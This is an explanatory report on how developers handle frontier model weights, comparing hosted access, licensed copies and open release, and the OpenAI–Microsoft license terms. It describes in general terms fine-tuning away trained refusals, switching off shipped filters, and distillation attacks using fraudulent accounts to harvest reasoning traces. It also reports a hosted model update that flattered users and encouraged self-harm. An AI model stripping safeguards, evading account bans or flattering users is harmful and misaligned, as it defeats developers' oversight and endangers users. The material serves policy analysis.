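# Licensing and openly releasing frontier model weights: what control the developer keeps

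## What weights are and what their holder can do

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous set of examples, while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the outputs fit the examples better. The finished weights are stored as a computer file. Anyone with that file, the matching code and enough hardware can run or change the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

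Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, handle the weights in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models and sell access over a network. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published weights that anyone can download. A developer can also license its weights privately to one large partner, which holds or runs a copy under contract. The choice determines how much the developer can later do about harmful use of the model and about competitors who want to use it.

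### Running a model from its weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token of the user's text into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every token that could come next. It picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, doesn't change the weights, so an exact copy works as well on the holder's machines as on the developer's.

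OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open models has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers and uses about 5.1 billion of them for any one token. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes), small enough for a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training the model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or roughly 240 years on one chip, and someone who downloads the file does not have to pay for that computation.

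The largest open models need much more than one chip. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that serving and fine-tuning them still takes expertise and resources, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Hardware is therefore a barrier to misuse, but the developer does not control it.

### Fine-tuning needs a copy, distillation needs only outputs

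Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional examples, usually far fewer than were used in the original training. It changes the weights, and therefore the model's behavior, and produces a derivative model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Someone else might train the same model to stop refusing harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests with compliant answers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on widely available weights that customizing a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Some ways of modifying a model need no new data, such as pruning, which removes part of the weights, and merging several models into one.

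All of these methods operate on the weights themselves, so someone with a copy has to carry them out. The developer can do this for customers. Several companies fine-tune their models on examples that customers upload, which gives the customer the changed behavior while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job. This protection is imperfect, because users have removed safeguards through such services too, as NTIA acknowledged.

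In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights throughout. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*, the aim is to preserve as much of the teacher's capability as possible with less computing power, rather than to make an identical copy. Nearly every large AI company distills its own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions.

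The dispute is about rivals who distil models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields training material on how to reason as well as on what to conclude. Anthropic is an interested party, and it also used these allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. But nobody disputes that distillation works without any weights leaving the developer's servers, so keeping the weights secret only partly protects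 the model's capabilities.

A fine-tuned model starts with everything in the original, including its flaws, while a student learns only what appears in the outputs it trains on. Anthropic argues that such students are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards. That seems plausible when the outputs are mostly about coding, for example, because they would contain few refusals to imitate.

### Which safeguards a copy carries with it

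Developers build some safeguards against harmful use into the weights, by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as logs, identity checks, programs that screen prompts and answers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

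A copy of the weights includes only the safeguards trained into the model. On a hosted service, a request for help with a chemical weapon has to get past a filter on the prompt, the model's own refusal and a filter on the answer, and the user may lose their account. If someone runs the weights on a private machine without adding safeguards, the model's refusal is the only barrier. OpenAI warns that some adopters of gpt-oss will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products.

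A developer can ship filters along with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters very valuable, but note that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Safeguards inside the weights, such as trained refusals, are harder to remove and can take a lot of work to undo. Still, they judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models for that purpose.

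### Five arrangements

Bengio and colleagues rank ways of sharing a model on a scale of seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, according to what users can reach. Their scale has no level for a copy that goes to one named partner, so a developer weighing a partnership needs a slightly different list:

1. Hosted access. The developer keeps the only copies, and users reach the model through an application or a programming interface (API).
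2. The developer's model in a partner's cloud. The partner supplies the servers and often the customers, while the developer manages the deployment and holds the keys to the weights.
3. A licensed copy confined to one platform. The partner holds the weights and runs them itself, but the contract allows this only within a named product or cloud and forbids changes.
4. A licensed copy the partner may modify. The partner may also fine-tune the weights and build derivative models.
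5. Open weights. Anyone can download the file.

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models is roughly this kind of partner contract, though real contracts rarely match one item on a list exactly. The most important difference is between hosting the weights in a partner's cloud and licensing a copy to the partner. A cloud partner has machines with the weights on them, while a partner with a licensed copy can also operate the model on its own.

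### Five powers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. The list covers four powers: seeing how people use the model, refusing users, changing the model and withdrawing it. All four serve safety, but commercial control requires a fifth, keeping rivals from using the model.

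The table shows what the developer can do in practice. The entries for the partner's cloud and the licensed copies are deduced from who holds the keys and who runs the servers, and a specific contract could change any of them.

| Arrangement | See use | Refuse users | Change the model | Withdraw it | Keep rivals from using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
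| Developer's model in a partner's cloud | Partly | Shared with the partner | Yes | Yes, if the contract permits | Partly |
| Licensed copy, one platform | What the partner reports | Through the partner | If the partner installs the new version | If the partner deletes its copy | By contract |
| Licensed copy, modifiable | What the partner reports | Through the partner | As above, and the partner makes its own changes | If the partner deletes its copy and all derivatives | By contract, and the partner may become a rival |
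| Open weights | No | No | Only by publishing another version | No | No |

A developer that hosts its model can refuse users, but not reliably, because a refused user can come back under another name. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it says resellers ran networks of fake accounts and replaced each banned account with a new one. Defenses help, and IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Defenses are less effective when distillers buy other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a trade in logs from legitimate accounts, where the distiller never contacts the developer.

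A developer that runs its model in a partner's cloud may still know little about who is using it, because the partner signs up and bills the customers. Anthropic described reseller networks that spread their traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Splitting traffic this way can hide a pattern that would be obvious in the combined traffic. In some cases, Anthropic relied on industry partners to corroborate its suspicions.

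A licensed copy does not update automatically when the developer changes the weights. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can send the partner corrected weights, but the flawed version keeps running until the partner replaces it. When the license ends, the developer also relies on the partner to delete its copy, and has to find some way to check. Withdrawing the weights is harder if the license lets the partner modify them, because the derivative models contain much of the original.

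Even so, licensing a model preserves more control than releasing its weights openly. The safety powers pass to the partner, who can log requests, close accounts and switch the model off. With open weights, nobody has these powers over all copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that now has over 3 million downloads a month. The worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was likewise possible only because they were hosted.

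A developer cannot recall open weights, but takedowns can limit their use somewhat. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual malicious users. NTIA observed that takedown requests are more effective against large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centers. These measures do little to stop a determined holder who has saved a copy. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that has no central server from which to remove files.

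### The right to forbid and the ability to prevent

Several entries in the table rest on a contract, which gives a developer legal control (the right to forbid something) but not practical control (the ability to prevent it). Meta's license for its Llama models, for example, puts conditions on what downloaders may do. If a company breaks those conditions on its own servers, Meta has a legal claim, but the model still runs and no traffic passes through Meta that would reveal the breach. NTIA says more generally that use restrictions in AI licenses can be hard to enforce.

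A developer that manages its model in a partner's cloud may be able to switch it off within minutes, even though its contract with the partner requires it to keep providing the service.

Some researchers hope to build practical control into the file itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses Deep-Lock, a method that might encrypt the weights so that only someone with the right key could modify them. The paper describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding, and no entry in the table relies on them.

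### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are only open-weight, although news reports often call any of them "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a license that lets people use, study, change and share it for any purpose. For AI models, Bengio and colleagues extend this definition to the essential components, including the weights, code, training data and documentation, but note that experts still disagree about which components a release must include. Llama falls short because its license is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running the models but not for training them. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, comes with its data and training code, but its license also restricts use.

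According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, open weights let anyone with the right setup run the model, while open source lets them build a similar one. The license affects the developer's control more than the release of training data does. Publishing the weights already ends practical control over the copies. An open-source license also gives up most of the legal control, whereas a restrictive license like Llama's keeps the developer's right to object, though it is uncertain how a court would treat that right.

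## Choosing between hosted access, a licensed copy and open release

Most large developers now keep their strongest model on their own servers and publish the weights of a weaker one. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all launched new top models in November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' announcements, lists all of them as hosted only. Three of the four companies have also published weights for other models. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two days before it launched the hosted GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one capability score, rates gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150.

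Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of their flagship models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That is about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has. Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and released its weights later.

Meta has changed course twice. It built its reputation on the downloadable Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered their successor, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model. It then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August and of Muse Spark Open in October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He counts more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model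 from the American company Reflection.

| Developer | Hosted only | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (November 2026) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | No Claude model |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) |
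| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Llama series, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open |
| Moonshot AI | | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
| Mistral AI | | Mistral Large 4 |
| Amazon | | Ergo (late 2026) |

### What each choice earns and gives up

A developer that hosts its model earns money on every token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek charged $1.74 and $3.48 for V4 Pro at its release. The models differ in quality, but DeepSeek also has less freedom to raise its prices because anyone with the hardware can sell access to the same weights.

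A developer that offers only hosted access loses some customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these customers as wanting a model that runs on their own machines, sends no data to the developer, and changes only when they decide to change it. A hospital with strict privacy rules might refuse any service that runs the model elsewhere and sends data to the developer.

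Licensing a copy of the weights brings in a partner's money, data centers and customers, but the developer gives up sole custody and can't count on the partner's business forever. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* reports that Microsoft is replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook with its own MAI models, largely to cut costs. A partner that holds a copy of the weights can reduce its purchases this way and still keep the model, unless the contract requires it to return the copy.

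Open release earns nothing per download, so the developer has to profit from something else, such as cloud services, chips or a reputation that attracts staff and investors. It does seem to attract programmers. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, puts Chinese laboratories at 73 percent and American ones at 19 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in the latest week tracked by 3 December. Those figures don't separate open models from closed ones, however, and American models had 81 percent of the app download market in the third quarter. Use of an open model also doesn't always bring its developer revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end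 of March, but the models' developers receive a share of the revenue only if their licenses or a separate deal require it.

Open release is the only one of these choices that a developer can't reverse. A developer can host a model today and license or publish it next year. Once it publishes the weights, it can only keep later models closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark while copies of Llama stayed in circulation. A developer that licenses a copy can regain exclusivity if the partner deletes everything.

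This is a reason to offer hosted access before releasing the weights. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3, opening hosted access on 16 July 2026 and promising the weights by 27 July. In the interval, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they published UK AISI / CAISI (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights at that point, but it went ahead with the release. Waiting also has a drawback, because an open model attracts the most attention while it is the best available. Lambert notes that Reflection and Mistral had announced their scores in October, but Meta published the weights of a smarter model before either had released its own.

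### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models limits both how long a hosted model can offer capabilities that no downloadable model has and how long withholding the weights can keep people from using a dangerous capability without supervision.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. A model can pass this generous test while probably still being worse, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the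 lag grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

AISI measured only cyber skills, in two open models. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model just under seven months older.

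These results give AISI's headline range of four to seven months for the lag behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at cyberattacks. AISI also warns against projecting the trend forward, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it has recorded.

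Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using benchmarks that included some never made public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI calculated a lag of about two months. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Developers can train toward public tests, deliberately or not, so results on hidden tests deserve more weight.

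Later estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag can disappear on a single test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at financial research. A developer making a safety decision needs the lag for the specific danger it is worried about, but nobody has published a comparable figure for dangers outside cyber.

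### The marginal-risk argument

The dispute over open release goes back to two papers. Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not openly release some of the highly capable models they would soon build, at least at first. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in effect, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that critics had not shown how much danger open models add.

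Kapoor and colleagues set out steps for measuring the risk that open models add. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and checks how well existing defenses cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard the new harm would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped the comparison with existing tools. Others have built on this work to argue against restricting open models, and their argument has three main premises.

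**The relevant risk is what a release adds to what attackers already have.** Almost everyone accepts this, but the answer depends on which existing models attackers are assumed to have. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. K3 added nothing by comparison with the American models, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards, which a criminal using the public versions would have to get past. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its lead over GLM-5.2 did add something for an attacker who needs a model without supervision. K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The comparison with open models is fairer where hosted safeguards work reasonably well, and the comparison with closed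 models is fairer where attackers evade those safeguards easily.

**Existing defenses can prevent most of the harm.** An email filter stops a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. The recent tests don't show whether this holds for network attacks, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's one success means it can break into a small, weakly defended network if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Many real organizations might have networks like that.

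In 2024 it was reasonable to say that there was little evidence open models had made most threats worse, though Kapoor and colleagues already saw added harm from open image models that people used to make fake sexual pictures. By 2026 governments had measured rising cyber capability in open models, but capability in a test doesn't show how many extra attacks the models have led to.

Seger and colleagues started from the fact that nobody can undo a release, which even defenders of open weights now concede. They argued that developers could provide many benefits of openness by other means, such as special access for researchers and release in stages. That argument has held up only partly. AISI says that some safety research, including its own, needs the weights themselves, and no researcher program gives a hospital a model it can run on its own computers.

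The two papers disagree more about the burden of proof than about the facts. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a release. Seger and colleagues think a developer should wait for evidence of safety when a step is irreversible and the danger is severe enough.

### Small steps that add up

When developers measure each release against the best open model already available, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. OpenAI used this kind of comparison for gpt-oss. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, found that another open model already scored at or near its level, and concluded that the release might add only a small amount of biological risk. The next developer can make the same comparison with gpt-oss as part of the baseline.

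Four open models from Epoch AI's list illustrate the problem. Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Each gain was at most 3.4 points and within the uncertainty of the scores, but together they came to almost 6 points in nine months, compared with roughly 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

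A developer can argue that holding back would change little because someone else would take the same step. That may well be true, but if every developer relies on this argument, nobody decides whether the combined effect of their releases is acceptable. One remedy is to compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date. This shows the assessor the whole increase since then, but it also makes the latest developer answerable for capabilities that others have already made public. Another is to set an absolute limit, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and not release the weights of any model that exceeds it, however small the developer's own advance. This works only if most of the leading open developers observe the limit.

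### What withholding one model buys

Suppose open models trail the frontier by exactly four months and a company launches a new frontier model on 1 January. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download that level of capability the same day. If it only hosts the model, that capability becomes downloadable four months later, around 1 May, when somebody else's open model catches up.

The four-month lag assumed that the model expected to catch up on 1 May would be openly released. If its developer withholds it, the capability stays closed until the next-best open developer reaches the same level. If that takes another month, withholding the model has delayed open access by one month and increased the lag to five.

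| Model withheld | Capability open if published | Capability open if withheld | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| The model that would have become the best open one | 1 May | 1 June, if the runner-up is a month behind | 1 month |
| A model that an open one already matches | Already open | Already open | None |

On general capability, gpt-oss-120b belongs in the last row, because Qwen3-235B, which was released eleven days earlier, scored higher. Kimi K3 is closer to the middle row. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. If GLM-5.3 was as capable, keeping K3 closed would have delayed the open release of a model at that level by about three weeks.

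The example leaves out the effect of one release on the next. Publishing a frontier model lets other developers study and build on it, so later open models would probably arrive sooner too. Withholding the weights would then cause a delay of more than four months. If all the leading open developers withheld their weights together, the delay would have no fixed end.

The value of a four-month lag depends on the danger. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar models. Companies can patch a lot of software in four months, but developing and distributing a vaccine would take several years even in the best case, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A short delay therefore helps little against biological weapons, and it matters much more whether anyone publishes a model that could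 help make them at all.

### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Kimi K3 made this a political dispute. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, and on 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories at its launch, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

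The signatories argue that open weights let organizations build on advanced models cheaply, keep the market competitive, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail or be broken into, and outsiders may be unable to tell. They want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', and many researchers to look for flaws. The Cato Institute goes further and considers government restrictions on open models currently a greater risk than the models themselves. It also points out that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. This strengthens the case that open models are useful, but weakens any defense of open release that assumes they are too far behind to matter.

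Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Amodei responded on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition, he wrote, but would not stop criminals or a hostile government. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control but disagreed on safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as an example where the opposite seems likely.

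Critics see commercial motives on both sides. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want cheaper ones. According to The Decoder, Microsoft rents out servers and gains if no single laboratory becomes too powerful. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed laboratories, were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies. OpenAI signed the letter within days. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open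 Markets Institute Europe says he believes many of the safety concerns are genuine, but adds that the laboratories are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

The simplest version of this charge doesn't fit Anthropic, which opposes the ban that would have helped it most, though its alternatives would still hurt its Chinese competitors. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests bear most directly on a developer's choice because they would come before open release, the one step the developer can't reverse. Amodei admits that they would have to be global, including China, to be effective. If they bound only American developers, a capability that failed the test in the United States could still become available a few months later in a model downloaded from elsewhere.

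## Writing the license for a large partner

A developer that licenses its weights to one partner can set conditions before it hands over a copy. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models is the best-documented example. Microsoft has invested around $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. Its license lets it use OpenAI's models in products such as its Copilot assistant. The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. These revisions made the commercial terms more definite, but the published safety terms remained only a few words long.

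### The published record

OpenAI and Microsoft have published summaries of their agreements, but not the full text. Their 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's shift toward profit-making. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

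Other court papers describe the deals. An index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists an 11-page statement of undisputed facts that covers Microsoft's investments. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the filings, reports that a joint development agreement accompanied each investment and gave Microsoft rights to commercialize OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). OpenAI confidentially sent US regulators a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Any contracts attached to that draft therefore stayed private.

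The table's column on the original terms relies mostly on press and court accounts. The other columns rely on the companies' own announcements, except for the amount of the payment cap, which comes from the press. An announcement can omit conditions in the contract.

| | Original terms, 2019–2024 | Statement of January 2025 | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
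| Scope | "Pre-AGI technologies" | OpenAI's IP, including models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products | Models and products, including post-AGI models; research IP on separate terms; no consumer hardware | Models and products |
| End date | 2030, or earlier if OpenAI's board declared AGI | 2030 | 2032; for research IP, 2030 or verified AGI | 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI's API only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Exclusive IP rights and API exclusivity until AGI | None, but products ship first on Azure |
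| AGI terms | Board decides; later reportedly a profit test of about $100 billion | Not mentioned | OpenAI declares AGI, an expert panel verifies it | Payments no longer depend on technical progress; nothing else stated |
| Payments | Revenue shares in both directions | Revenue shares in both directions | Revenue share until verified AGI, spread over a longer period | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, up to a cap reported as $38 billion |

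### The original AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this statement and the later versions. OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and the AGI clause gave its board a way to withhold the most powerful technology from a commercial partner.

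Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights altogether, so it would have had to stop using the models. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), Microsoft could have kept using the existing models but risked losing any developed after the declaration. On this account, Microsoft would have had a frozen copy, meaning weights that it could still run but that OpenAI no longer updated.

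The Information reports that Microsoft's executives were not very worried about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy. As the models improved, the definition became a problem, because it is hard to measure whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board alone would have decided. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would be reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

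This figure is close to what Microsoft stood to receive. Ithildin lists target returns of $20 billion on Microsoft's 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, a total of $92 billion. California Insider reports the same total from a Microsoft memo shown at the trial. The financial test protected Microsoft from OpenAI making a declaration just to escape the license, because OpenAI first had to have technology that could earn enough to pay its investors.

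The profit test also made the clause nearly useless for safety. A model might help someone build a biological weapon long before it could earn $100 billion, and a very profitable model might not be unusually dangerous. Even without the profit test, OpenAI would have had to declare AGI to stop Microsoft from running a single dangerous model under the clause, which would have put their whole commercial relationship in question.

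Microsoft's January 2025 statement confirmed its rights through 2030 and described them as rights to use OpenAI's IP within products like Copilot. It did not mention AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere.

### What Microsoft may use after October 2025

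Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's board no longer had the final say on whether the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. The companies did not say who would choose the panel or what test it would apply. In exchange, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but confirmation would end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research.

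The agreement separated OpenAI's research IP from the rest of its IP. Research IP covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, as well as "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Microsoft's rights to research IP last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Apart from those internal models, research IP does not cover weights, architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers), or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

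The announcement confused some readers. Lockwood asked in his notes whether Microsoft had rights to both kinds of IP on different terms. A press report, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, applied the 2030 limit to the weights as well. The companies' wording makes Lockwood's suggestion more likely, because it applies that limit only to research IP and excludes the weights of released models from that category.

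| Item | Research IP? | Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of a released model | No | Through 2032 |
| Code for running and fine-tuning that model | No | Through 2032 |
| Confidential methods for training new models | Yes | Through 2030, or until verified AGI |
| A model meant only for internal use | Yes | Through 2030, or until verified AGI |

The split gives OpenAI some protection against competition. In 2031 and 2032 Microsoft could still run and sell OpenAI's models, but it would no longer have rights to the methods behind them. It would have to develop its own methods to build the next generation.

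The split gives much less protection against misuse, because someone can fine-tune away a model's trained refusals without knowing how the developer trained it. Microsoft has both the weights and the fine-tuning code. It has strong reasons not to strip out safeguards, but a developer that used the same split with a less trustworthy partner would be giving that partner what it needs to remove them.

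### Guardrails, compute thresholds and open weights

The only explicit safety condition in the October announcement is that Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models come "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say whether the guardrails meant filters, limits on customers, tests before deployment or something else, or who would decide what was appropriate. If Microsoft wanted to offer a post-AGI model to everyone and OpenAI wanted to offer it only to vetted customers, the published wording would not settle the dispute.

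The words also apply only to post-AGI models. A model could be dangerous enough to need special handling without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. If the contract contains no other safety terms, OpenAI would have to rely on Microsoft's judgment or on its own practical control over such a model.

The earlier contract had barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to Ticong. The October agreement lifted this ban, and Microsoft has since released its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, compute thresholds would limit the computing power for the resulting models. OpenAI and Microsoft described these thresholds as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

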